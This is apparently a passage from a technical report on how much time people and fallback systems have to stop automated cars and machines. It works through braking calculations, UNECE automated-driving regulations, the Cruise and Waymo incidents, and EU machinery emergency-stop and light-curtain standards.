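Times from experiments with alerts also don't apply to a system that gives none. Adding the average time that an alert saves doesn't correct for this, because Zhang and colleagues' averages leave out drivers who never reacted.

Takeover time can end with a light touch on the brake, but some analysts treat the first control input as if it gave the driver full control. The US National Academies' *Human Factors Guidelines for Road Systems* (2025) note that drivers generally brake hardest late in the manoeuvre, when they are close to the obstacle. If a driver takes half a second to go from a light touch to full braking, the car travels up to 15 metres in that time.

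Finally, stopping the machine can create a new danger, which an analyst may overlook. Suppose another car is following 30 metres behind at the same speed. If the first car brakes at 7 m/s² and the second can brake equally hard, the second driver has about one second to respond, including the delay in her brakes. The average driver takes 1.1 seconds to brake for an unexpected object, so she may well hit the car in front. The analyst therefore needs to test separately whether the following driver has enough time to respond.

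### When the inputs are uncertain

The road example assumed a single braking rate, but drivers often brake less hard than their cars allow. For drivers who met an unexpected obstacle, the National Academies give average decelerations of 5.4 m/s² on roads with good grip and 4.2 m/s² on roads with poor grip. The table shows how much the result changes with the braking rate if everything else stays the same.

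| Braking | Deceleration | Braking distance | Time left to press the brake |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Emergency stop in the road example | 7.0 m/s² | 67 m | 2.5 s |
| Average driver, good grip | 5.4 m/s² | 86 m | 1.9 s |
| Average driver, poor grip | 4.2 m/s² | 111 m | 1.1 s |
| Level that about 85% of drivers reach | 3.7 m/s² | 126 m | 0.6 s |
| Snow, using FHWA's figure | 2.2 m/s² | 216 m | None |

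A manual driver who needs 2.0 seconds passes the test with full braking but narrowly fails it with average braking on a good road. On snow, the car can't stop within 150 metres even if she brakes the moment she sees the vehicle.

The timing of the first perceptible sign can be just as uncertain. According to the National Academies, drivers notice a dark, low-contrast obstacle from about half as far away if they aren't expecting it. If the driver in the example could see the stopped vehicle from 75 metres instead of 150, she would have less than a tenth of a second to press the brake. Darkness can also increase the time needed. The National Academies estimate that people need 5 seconds or more to perceive and react to an obstacle in poor visibility, compared with 1.6 seconds in good visibility.

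Crash investigators can't always settle these figures afterwards, either. Estimates for the Tempe crash, for example, differ. For Autopilot crashes, NHTSA measures how long a hazard was visible up to the moment of impact. A hazard visible for 4.9 seconds, like the one in the road example, therefore falls into its group of 2 to 5 seconds, although the driver had only half of those 4.9 seconds to brake. For hazards visible for less than two seconds, NHTSA says only that prompt action could have made the crash less severe.

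One way to deal with uncertainty is to require extra time. In its guidance on fires at nuclear plants, the NRC distinguishes *feasible* actions from *reliable* ones. An action is feasible if a crew has demonstrated it within the time available. To be reliable, it also needs enough spare time for problems that a demonstration may leave out, such as smoke, a locked door, a stiff handwheel or a slower crew. The operators should also have time to recover from an initial mistake.

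An NRC exercise suggested doubling the demonstrated time, though the guidance doesn't make this a fixed rule. For Körber and colleagues' drivers, doubling the average gives 7.0 seconds, close to the estimated 99th percentile. But that percentile reflects only the differences between drivers in one experiment. The doubled time may not be enough if it also has to cover a wet road or a distracted driver.

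Analysts with better data can estimate the probability of running out of time, as NRC staff do for reactor operators. Suppose a slow hazard leaves a driver exactly 7.4 seconds after an alert. Her chance of being too late is 0.7 per cent by the log-normal estimate. If 7.4 seconds is instead the median, and nine out of ten such hazards leave between 4.5 and 12.2 seconds, the chance rises to about 3.5 per cent, because the hazards that leave less time add more risk than the others remove.

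If there are too few data for this, an analyst can repeat the four steps with a pessimistic and an optimistic value for each input. If the outcome stays the same, more precise figures wouldn't change the decision. Otherwise, the analyst can find which input changes the outcome and measure that one first. Until then, the pessimistic result is safer to rely on, because a designer who wrongly trusts a stop button may leave out a safeguard that would have prevented a crash.

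## Fallback rules for cars when the driver does not respond

Carmakers can build in a fallback that stops the car if the driver does not take over in time. International vehicle rules have required this for Level 3 cars since 2021, and now also require it for Level 2 systems. With a fallback, a missed takeover request need not lead to a crash, provided that the car has detected its own problem and can stop somewhere reasonably safe.

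### The handover, step by step

The rules come from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle forum includes countries well outside Europe. The first version, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), covered passenger cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane at up to 60 km/h. A revision, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), raised the limit to 130 km/h. Above 60 km/h, the car must be able to change lanes during an automatic stop, for example to reach the hard shoulder.

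While the system is on, it has to manage every situation, including its own failures. In an earlier example, a car travelling at 110 km/h had a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead, which left the driver 2.5 seconds to brake. Regulation 157 requires the car itself to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle at any speed at which the system operates. From 110 km/h, it would need 93 metres to stop at 5 m/s², which is fairly firm braking.

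When the system reaches a limit, the handover goes as follows:

1. The car issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a "transition demand". It must do so as soon as it detects a failure or an unexpected event, such as missing lane markings. If it knows about the event in advance, as with a motorway exit, it must ask early enough to stop before the exit if the driver doesn't respond.
2. The driver sees the request and also hears or feels it. Any built-in screen that she was using for something other than driving switches that activity off.
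3. After 4 seconds at the latest, the warning becomes more insistent and includes something she can feel, such as a vibration.
4. If she still hasn't taken over, the car begins to stop itself, at the earliest 10 seconds after the request. It turns on its hazard lights and aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s².
5. At a standstill, the system switches off, and the car may not move away until somebody operates it.

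Under the regulation, the car must normally wait at least 10 seconds before it starts to stop. The driver can still take over while it is braking, and the regulation sets no latest time for the stop to begin. The 10 seconds are therefore not a deadline for the driver, although people often describe them that way. The Department for Transport, for instance, describes the rule as requiring the driver to take over within that time.

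The car covers a lot of ground in the meantime. If it keeps its speed for 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², the distances are:

**distance = speed × 10 + speed² ÷ (2 × 4)**

| Speed | Distance in 10 s | Braking distance | Total | Time from request to standstill |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | about 200 m | 14 s |
| 100 km/h | 278 m | 96 m | about 375 m | 17 s |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | about 525 m | 19 s |

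A car at 130 km/h therefore has to issue its request at least 525 metres before a planned exit, or nearly 690 metres before it if the car brakes more gently, at 2 m/s².

The car's sensors may not detect an unexpected event 10 seconds ahead. The 2021 version required them to detect other road users at least 46 metres ahead, which a car at 60 km/h covers in 2.8 seconds. The driver can have 10 seconds to respond only because the car keeps driving and handles whatever it meets in that time. It may slow down, but it shouldn't stop during this phase unless the situation requires it, for example because an obstacle blocks the lane.

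### Why the car brakes gently

The limit of 4 m/s² makes the automatic stop longer, but it helps the people behind. Suppose a second car is following 50 metres back at 130 km/h, and its driver brakes at 5.4 m/s², the average on a road with good grip. She avoids a collision if the distance she needs is no longer than the gap plus the first car's braking distance. With *t* as her response time in seconds:

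**36.1 × t + 121 ≤ 50 + 163**

If the first car brakes gently, the driver behind has roughly two and a half seconds to start braking. If it braked at 7 m/s² instead, it would stop in 93 metres and she would have only 0.6 seconds. Since 95 per cent of drivers brake for an unexpected object within 2.0 seconds, nearly all could cope with the gentle stop, but hardly any with the hard one.

A gentle stop also gives the car's own driver longer to take over. But the automation must keep working for up to nine more seconds after the takeover request, and a system with a serious fault may be unable to do that.

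### When the driver gets less than ten seconds

UNECE allows two exceptions. The first is an imminent collision, which the regulation defines as one that braking at less than 5 m/s² can't prevent. The car must then immediately carry out an emergency manoeuvre, by braking as hard as necessary or by swerving if that is at least as safe.

During an emergency manoeuvre, the driver's right to intervene is weaker. The car may delay switching the system off until the danger has passed. It may also reduce or ignore the driver's input on any control if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. These provisions qualify the statement in the regulation's introduction that the driver can override the system "at any time".

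There is a good case for rules that let a car briefly resist the driver when its software predicts a collision. A driver who looks up from a film to see a stopped lorry may swerve without checking the next lane, as some students did in the video experiment, while the car has been tracking that lane. But the rule depends on the software being right about the collision. If the software has mistaken a shadow for a lorry, the car could briefly resist a driver who may be the only one who knows there is no lorry.

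The second exception is a severe failure of the vehicle or the automation, such as a loss of power, a brake failure or a sudden loss of tyre pressure. The car may then start stopping immediately. It may also be unable to meet the rest of the regulation, but it must still aim to hand over control safely. The driver could lose her 10 seconds when the automation is least able to cope without her. UNECE's definition covers failures of the automation itself only if they are very unlikely, so the regulation depends heavily on manufacturers making such failures rare.

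Neither exception helps with a silent failure, such as when the car doesn't detect a stopped lorry. The regulation requires continuous self-checks, which can reveal a dead sensor but are less likely to reveal that working software has misinterpreted data from a working sensor.

### Checking that there is a driver

The car must issue a takeover request if the driver leaves her seat for more than a second or unbuckles her belt. It must also look for signs that she is available, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it hasn't detected at least two of these signs in the past 30 seconds, it must treat her as unavailable and warn her. If she doesn't react within 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request.

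Suppose a driver falls asleep at 130 km/h just after passing the check. On the slowest permitted timetable, the car takes 30 seconds to classify her as unavailable and warns her for another 15. If it then waits the minimum 10 seconds and brakes for 9, it stops 64 seconds after she fell asleep and about 2.1 kilometres further on. This delay is acceptable only if the car can drive itself for that minute. In a Level 2 car, it could easily be fatal.

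During a takeover request, holding the wheel switches off the system only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example because she is looking mainly at the road ahead. If she presses the brake without holding the wheel, the car slows down but the automation keeps steering. A frightened driver can therefore start braking, the easier of the two tasks, without also having to steer.

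### How people used the time in a British simulator

For the Department for Transport's study, researchers at University College London and Loughborough University tested 97 people in driving simulators. Each completed eight drives in which the car drove itself for two to four minutes and then prompted them to take over. While the car drove itself, they watched a film on a phone in a cradle, played Tetris on a handheld phone, read a magazine, did a paper puzzle, sipped water or pretended to eat popcorn. In some drives they had no task.

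In one scenario, the car approached roadworks at 68 mph and the driver had to slow down. In the other, the car was moving in congested traffic at 37 mph (almost exactly the original limit of 60 km/h), and the driver had to speed up when the congestion cleared.

The participants didn't know about the 10 seconds. They had 30 seconds to take over and were told to do so as soon as they felt ready and safe. Many tried to be quick, but some took longer than 10 seconds because they were slow to respond or put their things away carefully, and even putting the lid back on a pen could delay a takeover.

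Under Regulation 157, a car could have begun to stop while these people were still getting ready to take over. Slowing down would at least have been appropriate near the roadworks, but in the clearing traffic the car would have braked to a standstill while the vehicles around it accelerated.

Some of the quick takeovers were worse than the slow ones. People with phones often continued their film or game after they started driving, which shortened their takeover time because they didn't put the phone down first. Magazine readers found it easier to stop reading, and took over more quickly and consistently. Hardly anyone checked the mirrors. Most looked at the road and the speedometer, and some looked at the car's display.

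Regulation 157 deals with only part of this problem. It requires the car to switch off films on its own screen, but the car can't switch off a phone. A driver who has one hand on the wheel but is looking at a game of Tetris should fail the attention check, though she might pass it a second later by glancing at the road. The check confirms where she is looking, but she may still not understand why she needs to take over.

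The study is weaker evidence about emergencies. The simulated car gave a beep and a visual alert, without the stronger warning that a real car must add within 4 seconds. People also tend to take their time when they have 30 seconds and see no obvious danger, as other takeover experiments have found. But nobody in the study had been reading for more than four minutes, and a driver an hour into a film may well take longer to put it away.

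The two laboratories also measured different things. In London, the takeover ended when the participant used the wheel or pedals, whereas in Loughborough the participant said "Ready to drive" and a researcher handed over control. Takeovers were slower and more variable at the roadworks, but the difference between the scenarios was less than half a second. The results suggest that 10 seconds is enough for many people in a calm handover but too short for some. A car that relies on those 10 seconds therefore needs a good plan for when the driver has not taken over by then.

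### Level 2 cars and drivers who seem attentive

Level 2 cars have separate rules under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which took effect in September 2024. The driver remains responsible throughout. The system checks that her hands are on the wheel, her eyes are on the road, or both. If she seems disengaged, it gives distinct warnings, and if she doesn't respond or take the necessary action, it brings the car to a stop.

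Under both regulations, the process ends with an automatic stop, but the triggers differ. A Level 3 car usually starts the process when it reaches one of its own limits, while a Level 2 car starts it because of something the driver has or hasn't done. If a Level 2 car drifts towards a barrier while the driver appears to be watching, the monitoring required by Regulation 171 would not trigger a warning.

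Such monitoring would have been useful in Tempe, but less useful for the drivers on Volvo's test track who saw the obstacle and still crashed. UNECE acknowledges in the introduction to Regulation 171 that monitoring systems can't directly detect whether a driver's mind is on the road, and that drivers tend to supervise less as a system gets better.

The regulation also allows Level 2 systems that may fail to recognise some conditions, and relies on the driver to compensate. This is much harder than responding to an alert. An automatic stop for drivers who fall asleep is worth having, but it does not make this task easier.

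### The 2026 rules for self-driving vehicles

Regulation 157 covers one kind of system on one kind of road, but in June 2026 UNECE's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted broader rules for automated driving, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* dates the announcement to 24 June. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US among the supporters and says automated driving must be at least as good as a competent human driver's.

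The rules appear in two texts because they fall under two treaties. Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The Global Technical Regulation belongs to a 1998 agreement whose members include the US. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member of the 1998 agreement is expected to begin its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and must explain in writing if it can't.

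Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object under the treaty, so the period runs until the end of January 2027. UN News had expected entry into force to take only about a month. The regulation fails only if more than one-fifth of the treaty's members object, which seems unlikely given how many large markets supported it.

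The new rules distinguish between systems that need a *fallback user*, a person who must take over on request, and systems that don't. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that a system that needs a fallback user must verify that this person is ready before it hands over control. If nobody is available or the person doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a *mitigated risk condition*, the rules' term for the state that a fallback should reach.

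China's mandatory national standard GB 44721:2026 imposes a similar duty. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises vehicle regulators' documents, it requires a Level 3 car to carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre if the fallback user fails to take over. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

The table compares the three UN regulations.

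| | Regulation 157 | Regulation 171 | Regulation 185 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Systems covered** | Level 3 lane keeping on motorway-type roads | Level 2 driver assistance | Automated driving systems, with or without a fallback user |
| **Who must watch the road?** | The car | The driver | The car |
| **What leads to an automatic stop?** | No response to a takeover request, or a severe failure | No response to warnings about disengagement | Among other things, a fallback user who is absent or doesn't respond |
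| **Status in December 2026** | In force since January 2021, with the 130 km/h limit since January 2023 | In force since September 2024 | Objection period until the end of January 2027 |

### How much time the new rules leave

The drafters of Regulation 185 relied less on fixed tests than those of Regulation 157. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces an account by one of the co-chairs, who explained that the rules depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict pass-or-fail criteria. (A *safety case* is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe enough.)

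This approach suits takeover times, which vary too much for one number to fit every handover. A manufacturer could argue for 8 seconds in light traffic and 20 seconds for a driver using a laptop. But an inspector would have to judge whether the argument is good, which is harder than checking whether a car waited 10 seconds.

The text also doesn't clearly define when a system-initiated handover starts, as Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, pointed out in September 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they don't want a handover to count as started when the user has only received an early notice to prepare. Until regulators define the start, two manufacturers could report different time budgets for the same handover.

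Under the same group's other proposals, the car would reduce its control gradually as the user took over, and could take control back if she was driving unsafely. She would need to be in a position to use the controls and to have shown an appropriate response; just holding the wheel would not be enough. If time ran out before she was properly engaged, the car would have to end the handover and stop itself.

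Their most useful proposal would require the car to go directly to a mitigated risk condition, instead of asking the user to take over, when there isn't enough time for a transition. This would put something very close to the time test into law. To comply, a manufacturer would have to estimate how long the user takes to respond and decide whether "enough time" means enough for an average person or for a slow one.

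### Where a car should stop

Most of these rules end with the car stopped, but engineers have struggled to define a safe stop. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020) records two definitions from that year. In January, it was a state in which the likelihood of a collision is "minimised" when a trip can't be completed. By June, it was a stable, stopped condition that a driver or system brings about to "reduce" the risk of a crash. The second definition is easier to meet, because a car that stops in the middle lane may have reduced its risk but still be far from the minimum.

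The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) likewise calls the term ambiguous and says it basically covers where a vehicle stops and what it does while stopped. The word "mitigated" in the 2026 rules is more accurate because it doesn't imply that the car has found the safest place.

Regulation 157 calls for the stopping place that reduces risk the most "under the given circumstances", including the traffic and any faults in the car. The options range from the hard shoulder to the car's own lane. If the car has to cross other lanes to reach the shoulder, it should generally avoid making other vehicles there brake harder than 3.7 m/s². It also normally has to wait 3 seconds after the manoeuvre begins before it starts to change lanes. If it can't detect the lane markings, it has to follow a suitable path based on the traffic and the road.

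The 2026 rules specify when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it should get there or where it should stop. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance that the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, and perhaps its hazard lights flashing. It might stop in its lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking space, depending on the situation and what it can still do.

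There has also been confusion about whether vehicles with a person on board may stop in worse places than those without. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes clarifying that, after leaving the conditions they are designed for, both types must aim for a safe location that complies with traffic rules. Another working paper, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), recommends deleting an explanation of how the two types might differ, because the experts hadn't fully explored the question and left it for the next phase of work.

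The gap extends to the accident data that regulators will collect. Manufacturers must report cases in which a vehicle needed to reach a mitigated risk condition and failed. But SAE's *ADS* (2026) points out that they need not report a vehicle that stopped in an unsafe place, and that the regulation doesn't define an unsafe place. They also need not report conflicts with other traffic on the way to the stop. A manufacturer whose cars regularly stopped just beyond a blind bend could therefore have no failures to report.

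Much of this is unfinished. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a British paper from September 2026 lists open questions about the definition, how to assess the risk and what a vehicle must do after it has stopped. In November, the working party sent a longer guidance document to the World Forum.

### When stopping, or moving to a better place, does harm

A crash in San Francisco shows how a fallback can injure someone. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but ran into her and stopped with her underneath. It then started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

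In its recall report to NHTSA, Cruise said the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. Pulling out of traffic makes sense after many minor side impacts, because a damaged car in a live lane endangers others. But with a person under the car, the only safe response was to stay still. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a collision.

The fallback depended on the same software that had misjudged the crash, so the more ambitious manoeuvre allowed the error to cause more harm. A passenger with a stop button might have helped if she had realised what had happened, but the car was empty. A bystander could see the danger but had no way to stop the car.

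UNECE's rules didn't apply to Cruise's taxi, and they might not have prevented it from moving again after it stopped even if they had. The 2021 version of Regulation 157 required a car to stop after any collision it could detect. The 2023 version requires the car to respond as national traffic rules demand, if a competent and careful driver would have recognised the collision. A car that has finished a minimum-risk manoeuvre can't move off without manual input, but one that has stopped after emergency braking may drive on by itself. The taxi did the worst of its avoidable harm after it had stopped, so a rule for such cases would have to keep the car where it is until somebody has checked around and beneath it.

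Staying still can also cause harm, especially when many cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Driverless taxis run by Waymo stopped at junctions and held up traffic. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and the company later said they had handled more than 7,000 that day. But the cars sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and the power cut produced so many requests at once that the answers came late. The waiting cars made the congestion worse, even though each had a sensible reason to wait.

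Such a queue can grow quickly. In a hypothetical example, if 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, they can answer 40 a minute. A single car gets its answer in 30 seconds, but if 200 cars send requests at the same moment, the last one waits five minutes. The wait is ten times longer because the same event has stopped all the cars and they share a small group of workers.

A stationary taxi may be safe for its passenger during those five minutes while it blocks an ambulance. A company could hire more staff, but it would have to pay them to wait for a rare emergency. It could also let cars proceed without confirmation when a whole district loses power, or have them leave the junction before requesting confirmation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the British government suggested in October 2026 that regulators consider new requirements for how a vehicle should perform when expected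 remote support does not arrive.

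## Emergency stops and protective stops on machines

Most factory machines can safely stand still, so a stop button is much more useful on them than in a car on a motorway. EU law requires an emergency stop on nearly every machine, but manufacturers must not rely on it as the main protection. The time test shows why this restriction is sensible.

A person triggers an *emergency stop* by hand. A *protective stop* happens automatically when a safeguard detects a problem, such as someone reaching through a *light curtain*, a row of light beams in front of the machine. An emergency stop can't begin until a person reacts, whereas the only delay in a protective stop comes from the sensor and the machine.

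### What the rules require of a stop button

The EU's Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It requires emergency stops that people can identify, see and reach quickly. The stops must work in every operating mode. After someone presses the button, the machine must stay stopped until someone deliberately releases it, and the release must not restart the machine.

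These rules cover more of the six questions about stop provisions than Article 14 of the AI Act does. Anyone within reach can press the button when there is "actual or impending danger". The machine must stop without creating additional risks, and connected equipment must also stop if it would be dangerous to let it run. The Regulation requires the hazardous process to stop "as quickly as possible", but it doesn't specify a number of seconds.

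The Regulation does not require an emergency stop on hand-held machines, or on machines where one would not lessen the risk, for instance because it wouldn't shorten the stopping time. Unlike the time test, the second exemption concerns how fast the machine stops, not how fast a person reacts. A robot that can hit someone within half a second still needs an emergency stop if the button would halt it sooner than the ordinary controls.

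ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), better known as ISO 13850, is the international standard for designing emergency stops. A single human action must be enough to trigger the stop, and nobody should have to consider the consequences before pressing the button. The designer has to work out in advance how the machine can stop safely. This removes much of the time a worker would otherwise need to understand the situation and decide what to do, an advantage that a supervisor in a moving car doesn't have.

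The button's physical design can also delay a stop. The European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices (MD Annex I 1.2.4.3)* (2015), a guidance note written for the older directive, points out that a split-second reaction may be crucial. Some manufacturers put a collar around the button to prevent accidental presses. The note rejects full collars in principle, unless tests show that a particular one is suitable, because a collar must not make the button harder to reach. It also rejects the "flap stop" on some small drilling machines, a hinged yellow flap with a red button that presses the ordinary stop switch underneath, because if a worker leaves the flap open, the red button isn't there when someone needs it.

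### A backup and never a substitute

The Machinery Regulation requires emergency stops to be "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". ISO 13850 has the same rule. An earlier edition (ISO 1996) already described the emergency stop as a backup, for example in case another safeguard fails.

The European Commission notes that light curtains, pressure-sensitive mats and laser scanners don't count as emergency stops, so a manufacturer that fits them must still provide a button. The button lets people stop the machine because of something a light curtain can't detect, such as smoke coming from a motor or a colleague's shouted warning.

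Machine builders are clearly instructed to follow this order of priority, which Article 14 of the AI Act only implies. An emergency stop button does not make a machine acceptable if the blade can reach a hand before anyone can react.

People still disagree about which safeguards should come first. France told the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) that a planned revision of ISO 12100, the basic standard on machine risks, would allow alternatives where fixed or interlocked guards are impractical. France considers this incompatible with the Regulation's requirement for physical barriers. Some participants replied that guards shouldn't be the only acceptable solution. Nobody is recorded as proposing to rely on the stop button instead.

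### Three ways to stop a machine

Engineers sort stops into three categories by what happens to the power. The table follows *Stop Category*, a summary of the European standard EN 60204-1 by the sensor manufacturer wenglor.

| Category | What happens | May it serve as an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | The power to the motors goes off at once | Yes |
| **1** | The machine stops under control, then the power goes off | Yes |
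| **2** | The machine stops under control and the power stays on | No |

Cutting the power immediately is simple, and it works even if the software that controls the motors has failed. But it may not be the fastest way to stop a machine. A heavy saw blade can coast for many seconds without power, whereas a powered motor can brake it. Cutting power can also create a new hazard. ISO 13850 mentions magnetic chucks, which hold a workpiece magnetically. If the emergency stop switched off the magnet while the workpiece was spinning, the workpiece could fly off.

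A category 1 stop avoids some of these problems, but it requires the controls to keep working for a little longer. *Protective stop and emergency stop*, from an ABB robot controller manual on ManualsLib, describes a stop in which the motors stop the robot and the power goes off after about one second. An analyst applying the time test needs to know when the arm stops moving, which may be well before the power goes off.

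A category 2 stop suits short interruptions because the machine can resume quickly, but a fault could set it moving again while someone has a hand inside. The Machinery Regulation therefore requires the control system to monitor the stop and maintain it. Robots that work close to people often use this kind of monitored stop when someone comes near, but their emergency stop button must trigger a category 0 or 1 stop.

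### How far away a light curtain must stand

A light curtain protects a person only if the machine can stop before she reaches the dangerous part. ISO 13855, the standard on where to place safeguards, turns this condition into a distance. The 2010 edition used the formula:

**S = K × T + C**

S is the minimum distance between the light curtain and the hazard, and K is the speed at which a person approaches. T is the time from when the curtain detects the person until the danger ends. C allows for how far a hand can get through the beams before the curtain detects it. For a curtain that detects objects 30 mm wide, C is 8 × (30 − 14), or 128 mm.

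If the machine takes 0.30 seconds to stop and the person approaches at 1,600 mm/s, a walking speed, the distance is:

**S = 1,600 × 0.30 + 128 = 608 mm**

This is another form of the time test. The person takes 0.30 seconds to cover the first 480 mm, the same time the machine takes to stop. The formula does not include her reaction time, so she is protected even if she is looking the other way.

The third edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), makes the calculation more detailed. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the new formula:

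**S = (K × T) + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z**

D<sub>DS</sub> replaces C and covers the furthest someone can reach through, over, under or around the safeguard before it responds. Z is an extra allowance for things such as measurement errors and brakes that weaken with age.

The engineer first calculates the distance using 2,000 mm/s, the speed of a reaching arm, which gives 728 mm in the example. Because this is more than 500 mm, she may recalculate with 1,600 mm/s, as long as the final distance is at least 500 mm. If 128 mm is still the largest reach allowance and Z is zero, the result is again 608 mm.

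The distance may not stay at 608 mm in practice. T must now include a tolerance, and an engineer who measures it has to use the longest of ten measurements. If these requirements raise T from 0.30 to 0.33 seconds, the distance grows to 656 mm. Adding another 50 mm for ageing brakes brings it to 706 mm. An installer who copied the old figure would have put the curtain almost 10 cm too close.

The formula covers people aged 14 and over who walk or reach towards the machine, but not those who run, jump or fall. Someone running at 3 metres per second would cover 900 mm in 0.30 seconds, so they would reach a machine 608 mm behind the curtain before it stopped. A person could also stand between the curtain and the machine. ISO 13855 requires further protection if someone could be completely inside the safeguarded area, since another worker might restart the machine without seeing them.

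A light curtain can be useless on a machine that stops slowly. If a saw blade takes 10 seconds to run down, the curtain would have to stand at least 16 metres away. The Machinery Regulation provides for a better option on such machines, a guard that stays locked until the danger is over, so the worker can't reach the blade too early, however fast she moves.

### What a person with a button can do

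Suppose the same machine has no light curtain, and a colleague keeps a hand near the emergency stop and watches for anyone who walks too close. When a woman approaches, he takes 1.5 seconds to notice her and hit the button, and the machine takes another 0.30 seconds to stop. She walks 2.88 metres in those 1.8 seconds. He would therefore have to start reacting when she is about 3 metres from the hazard, compared with roughly 60 cm for the light curtain.

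The difference is just as large if the machine moves towards the person. The table shows how far a robot arm travels between the first sign of danger and coming to rest, if it takes 0.1 seconds to respond to a stop command and then brakes at 5 m/s². The last row assumes that the colleague has to walk 4 metres to the button at 1.6 m/s, which adds 2.5 seconds.

| What triggers the stop | Arm moving at 1 m/s | Arm moving at 0.25 m/s |
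|---|---:|---:|
| Sensor, at once | 0.20 m | 0.03 m |
| Person beside the button, after 1.5 s | 1.70 m | 0.41 m |
| Person 4 m from the button, after 4.0 s | 4.20 m | 1.03 m |

If the arm is half a metre from someone's head and moving at 1 metre per second, nobody can use the emergency stop in time. At a quarter of that speed, a person beside the button can stop it in time, though with only 9 cm to spare. Slowing the machine down helps more than reacting a few tenths of a second faster.

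The 1.5-second estimate may well be too low. Even drivers who are watching the road take more than a second on average to brake for an unexpected object. A factory worker may be looking at another machine and may never have pressed the button before.

The person in danger may be unable to reach the button. If a conveyor belt moving at 0.5 metres per second catches a worker's sleeve 40 cm from a roller, the roller pulls her hand in 0.8 seconds later. A button on a pillar 3 metres away is no use to her if she is alone. ISO 13850 also covers emergency stops that work by pulling a wire or rope, and a cord along the belt would be within her reach. She would probably pull it too late to prevent injury to her hand, but the roller might stop before drawing in her arm.

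### Why accident records don't settle the question

European accident records are poorly suited to showing how often an emergency stop was out of reach or came too late. The European Commission has hired a contractor, CSIL, to analyse accidents with high-risk machinery. According to the Commission's draft minutes from April 2026, CSIL had to deal with inconsistent national data, limited details and different ways of reporting. It couldn't use the European Injury Database, which includes accidents outside work, because its data structure was incompatible.

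At the meeting, companies and governments asked for more attention to the root cause of each accident, particularly whether the machine was at fault. That would help, but to judge an emergency stop, an investigator would also need to record where the button was, who could reach it, when somebody pressed it and how long the machine took to stop. If the investigator records only that a worker lost a finger in a machine with a working stop button, readers can't tell whether the button was too far away or whether no human could have pressed it in time.

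Accident records, like the crash files on Level 2 cars, leave out most cases where a stop worked, so even good records wouldn't give a failure rate.

The Machinery Regulation could eventually lead to better evidence for some machines. Where a machine has a degree of autonomy and its behaviour can change by itself, software that performs a safety function must allow its safety-related decisions to be recorded, and the data must be kept for a year. Researchers could use these records to measure how long after the first sign of danger the machine began to stop. However, the Regulation provides for the records only so that manufacturers can prove compliance when an authority asks, and researchers would need another way to get them.

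### Robots that work beside people

A robot behind a fence can stop whenever someone opens the gate. A *collaborative* robot shares its workspace with people, so it would hardly ever move if it had to stop whenever someone came in. ISO 10218:2025, the current safety standard for industrial robots, covers two other methods that suit these robots. The robot can keep its distance from people, or it can touch them gently enough to do no harm.

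For the first method, sensors track where people are, and the robot slows down, changes course or stops as they approach. ISO 13855 calls this *speed and separation control*. The necessary distance changes from moment to moment because the hazard itself is moving. Pilz gives a formula for cases where the direction of a person's approach is unknown:

**S = (K × T) + D<sub>DS</sub> + S<sub>M</sub> + Z**

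The new term, S<sub>M</sub>, is the distance the robot travels before it stops. If the robot isn't speeding up when the sensor detects someone, it is:

**S<sub>M</sub> = v<sub>0</sub> × T − (d ÷ 2) × t<sub>m</sub>²**

Here v<sub>0</sub> is the robot's speed, d its deceleration and t<sub>m</sub> the time it spends braking. For the arm in the table, moving at 1,000 mm/s, T is 0.30 seconds, of which 0.20 are braking:

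**S<sub>M</sub> = 1,000 × 0.30 − 2,500 × 0.20² = 200 mm**

A person walking at 1,600 mm/s covers 480 mm in the same 0.3 seconds. The robot must therefore begin stopping when she is still 680 mm away, plus allowances for reach and measurement error.

If the arm has already slowed to 250 mm/s, it stops within 0.15 seconds and travels only 31 mm. At close range, the calculation uses the faster speed of a reaching hand, 2,000 mm/s, so the person covers 300 mm in that time. The total separation needed falls from 680 to 331 mm. A robot that slows down as someone approaches can therefore continue working much closer to her than one that keeps its speed until it has to stop.

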